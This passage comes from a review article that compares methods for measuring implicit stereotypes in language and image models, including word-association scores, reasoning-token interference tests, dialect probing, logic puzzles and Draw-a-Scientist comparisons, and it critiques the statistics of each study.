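| Arab or Muslim names | −0.11 | 0.75 |
| English learners | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Gender and career | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Gender and science | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Gender and power | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Islam | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Judaism | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Buddhism | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Disability | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Body weight | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Age | 0.42 | 0.70 |
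| Mental illness | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Unhealthy food | 0.11 | 0.71 |

Overall, the word scores lean clearly towards the stereotypes. In one reply GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, and its average on that test was 0.998. Bai and colleagues rank race as the most biased category, followed by gender, health and religion, based on t values, which depend on the number of prompts as well as the size of the lean. The scores in their tables, averaged over all four versions, are about 0.30 for race, 0.28 for health, 0.23 for gender and 0.15 for religion.

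The exceptions include sexual orientation, where the models favoured gay people. On race, the published article describes smaller biases against African and Arab names and none against Asian or Hispanic ones. In the tables of the paper's early version, however, all four are near zero for the main wording, and Black names average slightly below zero for every wording. One entry, GPT-4's score on Arab names, looks like an error. It is exactly −1 for the main wording, a complete reversal in all 50 runs, but between 0.12 and 0.56 in the pilot study and for the other three wordings.

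The names may be poor signals of race, since Johnson is listed as typically Black and Miller as typically White. Still, the racial associations in the word test were strongest when the prompt used the words "black" and "white" outright. This is somewhat at odds with the method's purpose, which is to get past a model's training against open prejudice.

Larger models tended to have higher word scores. Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.41 and GPT-4 0.39, while the three Llama 2 chat models averaged 0.03, 0.13 and 0.25, from smallest to largest. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment may have erased some information from small models that larger ones kept. The small models may also have scored low because they did the task badly, since sorting at random gives a score of about zero. Refusals lower the averages too. They appear as blanks in the tables, and the averages for each stereotype can be reproduced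 only by counting every blank as zero.

To compare these results with the embedding tests, the team used another OpenAI model's embeddings, because GPT-4's own are private. The embedding results correlated with the word scores at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 for averages by stereotype. The two methods broadly agree on which stereotypes are strong, but not on how strongly a particular prompt will bring them out.

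### Relative and absolute decisions

On the decision test, the eight models chose the option that disadvantaged the marginalised group about 65% of the time with the main wording. They refused about a fifth of all the decision prompts, most often those about guilt and weapons. Results for names again differed from those for labels, as Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab names had word scores near zero but some of the highest decision scores. One of the decision prompts adapts the résumé field experiment that Caliskan and colleagues used. GPT-4 wrote profiles of two candidates and tended to recommend the Black one for a secretary job and the White one for an executive job. Within GPT-4, however, higher word scores correlated with more discriminatory decisions.

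To check whether the comparison mattered, Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. It answered yes to 91% of the suggestions that a female student should study science and 100% of those that she should study humanities. This looks much fairer than the relative test, where it tended to assign women to the humanities and men to science. But the single-person format did not remove the bias, since GPT-4 agreed to give an unfavourable role to members of marginalised groups 85% of the time and to other people only 59% of the time.

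Bai and colleagues conclude that relative decisions reveal more bias, but these decisions probably also magnify it. A model that rates Ben only slightly more suitable than Julia for the management workshop, and always gives its more likely answer, will choose Ben every time. The relative test therefore overstates the strength of the underlying association, though the magnified effect is what matters to an employer who must fill one post from two applicants.

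### What the scores can be compared with

Bai and colleagues caution against directly comparing their word scores with human IAT scores, because nobody knows how to convert response times into choices of label. They nonetheless make such a comparison when they describe GPT-4's link between "black" and negative words as more extreme than people's.

The early version called the test "LLM Implicit Bias" and defined implicit biases as automatic and unintentional. The later version uses a name that does not imply this. The researchers do not regard zero as the ideal score, because a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype when asked to look for one. They recommend the test as a first sign of where to look for discrimination.

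### More models, languages and groups

The test needs only a prompt and a word count, so other researchers quickly adopted it. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, describes word association as a foundational method. Kumar, Jain and colleagues applied it most widely in *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), running versions of both tests on more than 50 models. They averaged each model's word and decision scores into one percentage, which ranged from 6% for Google's Gemma 2 27B to 99% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

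These percentages are on a different scale from the scores of Bai and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues computed the word score with the printed formula but kept only its sign, so a barely stereotyped sort counts as much as a perfectly stereotyped one. The result measures how consistently a model leans in one direction, but not how strongly. This helps explain how GPT-3.5 Turbo could score 98% on their word test and only 0.23 on the original. Gemma 2 27B's score of exactly 0% on decisions is also ambiguous. The decision scoring gives a zero to any reply that fits neither the stereotype nor its reverse, so a model that refused every question would score the same as a fair one.

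Scores on this scale give reasonable support to the main conclusion that newer and larger models are not reliably less biased. The smallest Llama 2 chat model averaged 40%, while the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models of similar size averaged 73% and 64%. OpenAI's scores fell from 99% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 59% for one version of GPT-4, then rose to 81% for GPT-4o. Larger or newer models were not consistently more biased either. Llama 3.1 scored 91% with 70 billion parameters and 76% with 405 billion. Kumar and colleagues attribute some differences to synthetic training data or changes in architecture, but did not test these explanations. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

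Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 both BBQ and the word test in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. Age had the lowest bias of any topic on BBQ. On the questions without enough information, the Arabic and Chinese scores were slightly below zero, meaning that the answers leaned against the stereotype. On the word test, age had the highest bias, above 0.75 in every language and almost 1 in Arabic. Bai and colleagues would predict this gap if alignment training had changed only the direct answers. However, the study tested only one model and used machine translation, which may have shifted the meaning of single words that had no sentence around them. The BBQ results are also based on only 100 questions per topic.

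In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) wrote new word lists instead of borrowing from the IAT. They listed common prejudices in consultation with transgender people, then turned them into positive and negative words in eight categories, such as risk, morality and appearance. Seven models had to write "transgender" or "cisgender" (not transgender) beside each word, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but on the word test most of them put the negative words with "transgender" more often, most consistently for appearance, risk and truthfulness.

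In the same study, the models then allocated medical appointments between one transgender and one cisgender patient. When asked directly, every model had answered that both should be treated equally. Yet the OpenAI and Gemini models gave the transgender patient more appointments for HIV tests and mental health, while most models favoured the cisgender patient for gynaecology and breast care. The differences shrank but did not disappear when both patients had equally urgent symptoms. This shows the gap between direct and indirect answers more strongly than the word lists alone, because the model has a practical reason to choose and the patients' needs don't justify preferring either.

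### Models' preference for their own names

If the word test reveals associations that a model acquired in training, scores should not depend much on an unrelated line of instructions. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) came across a case where scores did depend on such a line. They asked models to write their own name or a competitor's beside good words, such as "peace", and bad ones, such as "war". The score is the share of words sorted in the model's own favour, so 0.5 means no preference. On the public websites, GPT-4o scored 0.98 against Gemini and 0.90 against Claude, and Gemini and Claude favoured themselves just as heavily.

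The effect then vanished when the researchers sent GPT-4o the same task through the API, the interface that software developers use. A likely reason is that the website adds hidden instructions, which begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, while the API does not. Without them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were confused enough about their identity that, when asked which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0. The researchers could therefore assign each model an identity, true or false, in a single line:

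| What the API model was told | GPT over Gemini (GPT-4o) | GPT over Claude (GPT-4o) | Gemini over GPT (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Gemini over Claude (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.51 | not tested | not tested |
| Its true identity | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| That it was the competitor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o almost always favoured Gemini when told it was Gemini, and even favoured an invented model, Kingo, when told it was Kingo. It paired positive words with OpenAI rather than Google 98% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 10% of the time when told it was Gemini. The assigned identity had less effect on preferences between chief executives: the Gemini model itself preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman by a wide margin under either identity.

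Lehr and colleagues interpret this as a stored link between "self" and "good" that attaches to whatever name the model has. To rule out simpler explanations, they tried the instruction "You are not ChatGPT", which did not produce a preference for GPT, so mentioning the name was not enough. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference, which counts against the idea that they were acting out a loyal character to please the user. With no identity, both models still put good words with "me" and bad words with "not me" or "them". This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because "not me" contains a negation and may suit negative words for that reason alone.

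The preference also appeared in ratings. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 out of 7 to a job candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. Across 24 such tests of candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity in 20, usually by less than a quarter of a point.

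The study provides evidence both for and against the view that indirect prompts reveal stable associations. It found a strong preference that few people would have thought to ask about. But the same model produced a near-perfect preference, no preference or a near-perfect reversal depending on one sentence in its instructions. A word score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, and results from the API may not hold for the chatbot that the public uses.

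### Judging people by dialect

The word test usually names the groups, so it depends on the model either not recognizing that the task concerns prejudice or not changing its answers because of it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) uses a test that doesn't name the group. It adapts the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. The version for models, matched-guise probing, compares a model's responses to text in African American English and text in Standardized American English.

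"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" compares how language models respond to African American English and Standard American English. In one pair of sentences, the first begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the second begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each sentence in a frame such as "a person who says this tends to be" and record the probability the model gives to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. If "lazy" is more probable after the first sentence, the model associates it more with African American English. They used 2,019 tweets with translations that kept the meaning the same, plus a set of unmatched tweets, because speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things. The results were similar for both sets.

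Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models. Their adjectives came from studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans to pick the traits most typical of various ethnic groups. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the early version of the paper, lists each model's top five adjectives. Asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, it favoured "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". On average, the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any recorded in the human studies, including those from 1933.

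Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Given only a defendant's words, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of the standard dialect. In murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second to death.

The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for "going to", were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. It is unclear how far the models respond to race itself and how far to things that people associate with the dialect, such as class or schooling, though the effect on a job applicant whose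 writing a model screens would be much the same either way.

The word test is indirect because it names a group without asking the model to judge it, whereas matched-guise probing asks the model to judge a person without telling it the person's group. Concealing the group makes the evidence stronger, because the model cannot produce the stereotype just by recognising two contrasting labels and sorting the words in the conventional way.

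Bai and colleagues tested only aligned models, but Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no alignment training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open stereotypes rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The favourability of the hidden stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Larger models showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice.

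This is the best support so far for the idea that alignment changes a model's explicit statements about a group more than its hidden associations. However, GPT-3.5 differs from GPT-3 in more than its training on human feedback, and with nine prompts the study could have missed a modest improvement in the hidden associations. Hofmann and colleagues write that training on human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden stereotypes. In this comparison, the gap widened because the open answers became kinder while the hidden associations showed no clear change.

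## The view that an implicit measure must show interference

The LLM Word Association Test lets a model choose which name goes with each word, so it records a preference. The IAT instead assigns people a sorting rule and measures how much they slow down when the rule is incongruent with their associations.

A model may write "Ben" beside "office" whenever it is free to choose, yet have no trouble following an instruction to put men with family. A faithful adaptation of the IAT would therefore have to impose both this rule and its opposite, and compare the model's performance under each. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, argue that word-pairing scores may simply reflect biases in the training text. They add that such scores miss the speed and efficiency of processing, which psychologists treat as a key part of implicit bias. Stating the rule should also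 mean that the model doesn't have to guess what the tester wants.

### The Reasoning Model IAT

Lee and Lai replaced response time with the number of reasoning tokens. Each prompt in their Reasoning Model IAT lists the words in all four categories, such as eight male names, eight female names, eight career words and eight family words. It then gives a rule, for example "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", or the reverse. The model must then assign one name, such as "Steve", to career or family. Nothing carries over between prompts, so the order of the two rules cannot affect the result as it does in people.

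The researchers used the ten sets of words that Caliskan and colleagues had collected, restoring the rare names that the embedding test had left out. With 20 wordings of the request, this came to 12,920 prompts for each of five reasoning models. They measured interference as:

d = (mean tokens, incongruent rule − mean tokens, congruent rule) ÷ pooled standard deviation

OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, averaged 126 tokens when the rule put flowers with unpleasant words and 64 when it put them with pleasant ones. The pooled standard deviation was about 60, so d was 1.04. Negative scores in the table mean that the congruent rule took more tokens:

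| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 1.84 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness (list 1) | 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.32 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| The same (list 2) | 0.64 | 0.21 | −0.45 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
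| The same (list 3) | 0.65 | 0.09 | −0.43 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Men and women, career and family | 0.58 | 0.49 | −0.64 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Men and women, maths and arts | 0.53 | 0.42 | −0.74 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Men and women, science and arts | 1.05 | 0.28 | −0.56 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Mental and physical disease, permanence | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasantness | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

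Four of the five models showed interference on most tests. The interference was largest in o3-mini, which used 53% more tokens on average under the incongruent rule. Its token counts came only in multiples of 64, but this rounding applied to both rules.

In the age row, Lee and Lai report significant interference for all five models, but Qwen3-8B's difference was 23 tokens with a standard error of 27, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1's 0.34 in the same row looks like a copying error, since the token counts imply about 0.46.

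In DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B, the effects were largest on the two tests with no social content and small for race. On the first list of names, DeepSeek-R1's token count rose 4%, from 222 to 230. Calling flowers unpleasant is clearly harder for these models than calling them pleasant, but the evidence that pairing Black names with pleasant words is harder for them is much weaker.

### Difficulty or deliberation about fairness

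Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the pattern on seven tests, including all those on race and gender. Lee and Lai think its safety training is probably the reason. Claude refused 21% of the prompts, and nearly all the refused prompts were about race. Of these refusals, 84% came under the congruent rule, which on race meant putting Black names with unpleasant words. The researchers analysed the available reasoning text with a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. Talk of bias and stereotypes made up 88% of Claude's reasoning and less than 4% of any other model's.

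Claude reasoned for longer under the congruent rule, and Lee and Lai leave the cause open. It may have been hesitating over whether to apply a stereotype, but some of the details don't fit that explanation. Claude named the IAT in 1,231 answers under the incongruent rule and only 441 under the congruent one. The largest reversals were on gender, where it refused just 13 of 1,920 prompts and named the IAT twice.

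Deliberation about fairness may also explain some of o3-mini's scores, which otherwise look the most human. OpenAI does not release this model's reasoning text, but its token counts suggest this. Under the congruent rule, o3-mini averaged 64 tokens for flowers and insects and between 246 and 330 for the three race tests, even though the sorting task has the same form. The model probably used many of the additional tokens to decide whether to answer. All 761 of its refusals were on race, and 85% came under the incongruent rule. The researchers excluded refusals from the main analysis, but it would still have included answers that the model almost refused.

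This explanation does not work for flowers and weapons, which raise no question of fairness, or for the three models that hardly mentioned bias. A third possibility is that some of the questions are ambiguous. Some of the 20 wordings only ask which category a word belongs to, or which fits it best, without repeating that the rule applies. If the rule puts flowers with unpleasant words and the question asks where "rose" fits best, the model has to work out whether to follow the rule or the ordinary meaning, which would lengthen its reasoning only under the incongruent rule. Researchers could test this by comparing the wordings that restate the rule with those that do not.

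### Reasoning tokens and response times

The test also depends on reasoning tokens being a fair counterpart of response time. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025), gives the main evidence for this. The models used more reasoning tokens on problems that took people longer. Across seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and formal logic, the correlations between token counts and people's average response times ranged from 0.34 to 0.89.

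Those tasks have correct answers, and developers train reasoning models on problems of that kind. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, used a task with no correct answer. 1,854 people and six reasoning models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither had one, people took 31% longer and the models used between 51% and 306% more tokens. For single decisions, the correlation between people's times and models' tokens was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all decisions with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of decisions did not raise it in this way. Token counts are therefore useful for studying types of question, as Lee and Lai do, but of little use for studying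 a single answer.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found weaker agreement. 120 people and seven reasoning models chose the better of two explanations for what happened in the middle of a short story. People took longer on longer stories, so Arthur controlled for length. The remaining correlations ran from 0.23 to 0.55. Averaging gpt-oss-20b's tokens over 25 runs, at a setting that allows more variation between replies, raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, still reached 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

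Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that de Varda and colleagues assumed these correlations were causal. Models and people might both slow down on hard problems for unrelated reasons. This objection matters less for the Reasoning Model IAT, which requires models to use more tokens on harder tasks but doesn't require them to think as people do.

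Goodfire, an AI research company, found that a model's written reasoning often reads like real deliberation when probes of its internal activations indicate otherwise, especially on easier tasks. This finding is more troubling for the test. Putting "Steve" in the category that the prompt has just assigned to men is very easy, so some of the extra tokens may play no part in reaching the answer.

Even if tokens track effort, they do not show what the effort is for. In Davidson's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of its reasoning mentioned the topic, the replies and the number of likes more often when the slurs matched. The model used the extra tokens to weigh more considerations, including social ones, but a token count would look the same if the model were working to override an association. The comparison with humans also involves different kinds of thinking, because people solve logic problems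 by deliberate steps but must answer the IAT too quickly to deliberate much. Lee and Lai set no such time pressure and suggest that future versions limit the number of tokens. A more direct check would compare token counts with IAT response times word by word, as Porshnev and colleagues did with embeddings.

### Separating refusals from sorting errors

*A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) measured accuracy instead of effort. In each trial, a model saw one word and two pairings, labelled A and B. Under the congruent rule, for example, the word "salary" would come with the pairings male–career and female–family, and the correct choice is the one with "career". Under the incongruent rule, the pairings are female–career and male–family. The correct choice still contains "career", so any drop in accuracy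 must come from pairing "career" with "female" instead of "male".

Refusals can distort this comparison. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 80 incongruent trials and sorts everything else correctly. If researchers count the refusals as errors, they will find 12.5 percentage points of interference in a model that never broke the sorting rule. Cohen and Kincaid therefore fitted two statistical models. The first estimates the probability that a reply is valid, meaning a clear A or B. The second uses only the valid replies and estimates the probability that the choice follows the rule. Both allow some words to be harder than others. Interference is then:

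ΔP = probability of following the congruent rule − probability of following the incongruent rule

They ran 960 trials, with 80 for each combination of model, test and rule. The intervals in the table have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right:

| Model | Test | ΔP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet-4 | Gender and career | 0.086 | 0.026 to 0.173 |
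| Claude Sonnet-4 | Gender and science | 0.020 | 0.003 to 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gender and career | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gender and science | 0.002 | −0.002 to 0.011 |
| GPT-5 | Gender and career | 0.004 | −0.003 to 0.017 |
| GPT-5 | Gender and science | 0.001 | −0.003 to 0.007 |

Claude's interference on gender and career is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the congruent and incongruent labels and refitted the model, the estimate fell from 0.086 to about 0.004. Refusals don't explain it either, since Claude gave a valid reply in at least 79 of the 80 trials under every condition.

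The smaller figures are much harder to interpret. In 80 trials, 0.086 is about seven additional errors, with a plausible range of two to 14. Gemini's 0.017 is just over one error, and GPT-5's 0.004 is about a third of an error. The intervals for Claude and Gemini on gender and career overlap, so their ranking is uncertain. Cohen and Kincaid also did not test how much the results depend on the prompt's wording.

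GPT-5 gave 75 valid replies out of 80 (94%) in each of the four conditions, but its probability of a valid reply is about 98% in the first statistical model. This is probably because the estimate describes a typical word and gives little weight to the few words that led to invalid replies. If the researchers calculated interference the same way, they would have understated any interference that was concentrated in a few words.

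A bigger problem is that the task is so easy. A model that sorts almost every word correctly under both rules makes too few errors for them to reveal interference. Adults taking the IAT also make few mistakes, which is why its designers measured response times. Cohen and Kincaid rightly say that an absence of interference does not prove neutrality, but they also suggest that modern systems can substantially reduce interference. Their data fit that suggestion, but fit equally well with an association that makes GPT-5 reason more without causing errors. Recording reasoning tokens as well as accuracy would help to distinguish these two explanations.

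### Puzzles that contradict a stereotype

Another way around the problem is to make the task harder. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (Jahara, Dredze and Levy, 2025) does this with PRIME, a set of 6,048 puzzles. The solver uses clues to work out who has which job, food or other attribute, and each puzzle has only one solution. In the stereotypical version, the clues might make Alice a nurse and Ben a doctor. The anti-stereotypical version swaps their jobs, and a generic version replaces the names with "Person A" and "Person B". All three versions have the same logical structure, so a model that relies only on the clues should do equally well on each.

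The researchers counted how many swaps it would take to correct a model's answer. With two people, the stereotyped attributes are either right or swapped, so the average is simply the share of puzzles with an error. For the smallest puzzles, the error rates were:

| Model | Generic | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 28% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34% | 27% | 44% |
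| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35% | 21% | 46% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 41% | 24% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 16% | 46% |

All five models did best when the solution fitted the stereotype and worst when it contradicted it. Compared with the generic version, Qwen2.5 72B's error rate was 12 percentage points lower when the stereotype was right and 18 points higher when it was wrong. Performance on neutral attributes in the same puzzles hardly differed, which suggests that the stereotype did not disrupt the models' reasoning in general.

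Random guessing would solve half of these two-person puzzles, so most of the models barely beat chance on the anti-stereotypical version, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance. In the four-person puzzles, the largest, random answers would need about 1.9 swaps, and the models' answers needed between 1.66 and 1.82 when the solution contradicted the stereotype. Many of the errors may therefore be guesses by models that failed to work out the solution. The interference is still real, but the models may be falling back on stereotypes when they can't solve a puzzle. The results don't show that stereotypes override a deduction the models could otherwise make.

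Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason step by step reduced the gap between the two versions by 56% on average, and by more in the small puzzles than in the large ones, which supports this reading. In Jahara and colleagues' figures, telling the model to be unbiased left the gap unchanged for one size of puzzle and widened it for the other three, though they describe the results as mixed.

PRIME can show that an association leads to wrong answers, which a word-pairing prompt cannot. A model makes a mistake if it decides Ben is the doctor when the clues make him the nurse, whereas writing "Ben" beside "office" is not an error. The models tested date from 2024, though, and newer reasoning models may solve puzzles this small without error. Researchers would then need larger puzzles, or token counts, to detect any interference.

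### Simulated priming

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) draws on a different human effect, semantic priming. People recognise a word faster after seeing a related one, such as "doctor" after "hospital". The researchers simulated this effect in networks of associated words.

They built the networks from free associations. People had seen some 12,000 cue words and given the first three words that came to mind, with 100 repetitions for each cue. Three language models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku, had done the same task. The more replies connected two words, the stronger the link between them. To simulate priming, the researchers give one word some activation and let it spread. At each step, a word keeps half its activation and divides the rest among its neighbours in proportion to link strength. Suppose "man"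 starts with 100 units and its only links are to "strong" (strength 30) and "doctor" (strength 20). After one step, "man" has 50 units, "strong" 30 and "doctor" 20. Earlier studies found that activation levels calculated this way correlate with how quickly people recognise words after a prime.

The gender test used five pairs of starting words, such as "woman" and "man", and 50 stereotyped adjectives as targets. All four networks sent more activation to adjectives that matched the stereotype. The effect was strongest in the human network and weakest in Mistral's. On religion, the human network linked "muslim" with more negative words, while the three models' networks linked it with more positive ones.

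Unlike word-pairing prompts, the method gives people and models the same task, so their results are on the same scale. Bai and colleagues could not claim this for their word scores and the IAT. The networks also show the route between two ideas, which word-pairing prompts do not. In the human network, the path from "feminine" to "forceful" is longer than the path to "compassionate" and runs through several words to do with sex. The corresponding path in Haiku's network contains no such words. Comparisons of path length are less reliable, because Haiku's network has 64,599 links and the human one has 317,344. Haiku's longer paths between words that break the stereotype may partly reflect how little its replies varied.

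By Lee and Lai's standard, however, this does not test for interference in the model. The model only gives free associations, with no rule to follow or prime to respond to. The spreading happens in the researchers' software, with settings they chose, so they would still need to check whether the model itself shows any delay the software predicts.

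## The view that generated pictures show a model's stereotypes

Drawing tasks are also open-ended, but the respondent answers with a picture instead of words. In the Draw-a-Scientist Test, a child told to draw a scientist has to decide what the scientist looks like. Researchers now give text-to-image models the same instruction, on the view that any detail in the picture that the prompt leaves out must come from what the model has learned.

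### Children's drawings of scientists

The Draw-a-Scientist Test became well known through a 1983 study by David Wade Chambers. About 4,800 elementary school children, mostly in the United States and Canada, had each drawn a scientist between 1966 and 1977. Only 28 drew a woman.

Chambers scored each drawing for seven features: a lab coat, glasses, facial hair, research equipment, symbols of knowledge, technology, and captions such as formulae. Randolph College's *Draw-a-Scientist Test (DAST) Checklist* (2016) gives scorers examples, such as pens in pockets for knowledge and missiles for technology. In 1995, Finson, Beaver and Cramond extended the list to 15 items. Their version also covers whether the scientist is male, White, middle-aged or older, and indoors, and whether the picture contains light bulbs, signs of danger or secrecy, or a figure like Frankenstein's monster.

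Miller, Nolla and colleagues (2018), in *The Development of Children’s Gender-Science Stereotypes*, pooled 78 US studies with 20,860 drawings in which the scientist's sex was clear. The table gives the percentage of male scientists:

| Drawings | All children | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1977 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 1985–2016, average | 72% | 55% | 95% |
| 1985–2016, age 6 | 54% | 30% | 83% |
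| 1985–2016, age 16 | 82% | 75% | 98% |

Most of the evidence for change over time comes from the difference between the drawings Chambers collected and those from later studies. Among the later studies alone, the trend is weaker (p = 0.062), and it weakens further after controlling for age and other differences between studies. In *Kids Draw Female Scientists More Often Than They Did Decades Ago*, published in Scientific American, Miller puts the ratio in recent drawings at about two men to one woman.

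The figure of 54% at age six may not show an absence of stereotypes, because most six-year-olds drew their own sex and the results for girls and boys roughly cancelled out. Children also tend to draw their own sex when asked to draw any person. Miller and Lauer's review of nearly 100 studies found that by age six, children already think boys are better than girls at computer science and engineering. Those studies asked about ability, not appearance, so they don't contradict the drawings, but they are a reason not to interpret 54% as neutrality.

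A general habit of drawing men does not explain older children's drawings of scientists. Miller and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 206 elementary school children drew a scientist, a vet and a teacher. Men made up 66% of the scientists, 40% of the vets and 25% of the teachers.

A drawing of a scientist shows only one example, so a child who believes that a third of scientists are women may well draw a man every time. Children may also draw whatever makes a scientist recognisable, just as they might draw a crown to identify a king.

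In *Testing assumptions of the Draw-a-Scientist-Test (DAST)*, Toma, Orozco-Gómez and colleagues (2022) asked 1,799 Colombian students aged 7 to 19 to draw a scientist and then answer ten questions about their interest in a scientific career. Students who drew more of Chambers's seven stereotypical features were slightly more interested, though they should have been less interested if a stereotyped drawing meant "science is not for people like me". The features explained only 0.5% of the variation in interest beyond gender and school grade, and the sex of the drawn scientist explained none of it. Toma and colleagues suggest that the drawings may show society's shared image of a scientist instead of the child's own view. That would make the test a poor measure of attitudes, but a child who knows the shared image still associates science with men.

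### From one drawing to a thousand images

The main argument for using pictures is that an underspecified prompt forces the generator to fill in the missing details. For example, a sentence about a surgeon can leave out the surgeon's sex, but a realistic portrait usually has to show it. Psychologists use inkblots on a similar principle.

A second advantage is that researchers can collect a thousand pictures from one model and examine their distribution. A text-to-image model typically starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt, so new noise gives a new picture. The model also has no sex of its own that could influence the sex of the people it draws.

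Even so, a thousand pictures may all show the most typical case. As with the choice between Ben and Julia, a generator that always produced the most likely figure would make a modest association look like a complete one. How close real generators come to this depends partly on the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture. The percentages are therefore better evidence of an association's direction than of its strength.

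Lee (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Generates Stereotypical Images of Scientists but Can Also Detect Them*, gave the classic instruction to Midjourney 6.1, a commercial image generator. The prompt was "draw a scientist" and the settings were the defaults. Of the 1,100 images, Lee, who has a doctorate in science education, scored 100 on the 15-item checklist. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images, scored all 1,100. The table compares the two sets of scores for the shared 100 images with the US children's drawings. The last column is the agreement to expect if the model's scores had been shuffled among the images:

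| Feature | Children's drawings | Midjourney, Lee's scores | Midjourney, GPT-4.1 mini's scores | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab coat | 50% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Glasses | 38% | 97% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Male | 73% | 81% | 83% | 72% | 70% |
| White | 79% | 85% | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| Indoors | 78% | 60% | 75% | 57% | 55% |
| Middle-aged or older | 18% | 58% | 56% | 56% | 51% |

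Midjourney's pictures of scientists include lab coats and glasses far more consistently than children's drawings do. These features make a figure recognisable as a scientist, so the results fit the idea that Midjourney, like the children, is producing a symbol. Its pictures also lean strongly towards men, but not much more than the children's drawings do.

Lee treats the average agreement of 79% as fair and concludes that the model can detect stereotypes. However, two scorers who both mark about four images in five as male will usually agree even if they are looking at different pictures:

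chance agreement = (0.81 × 0.83) + (0.19 × 0.17) = 0.70

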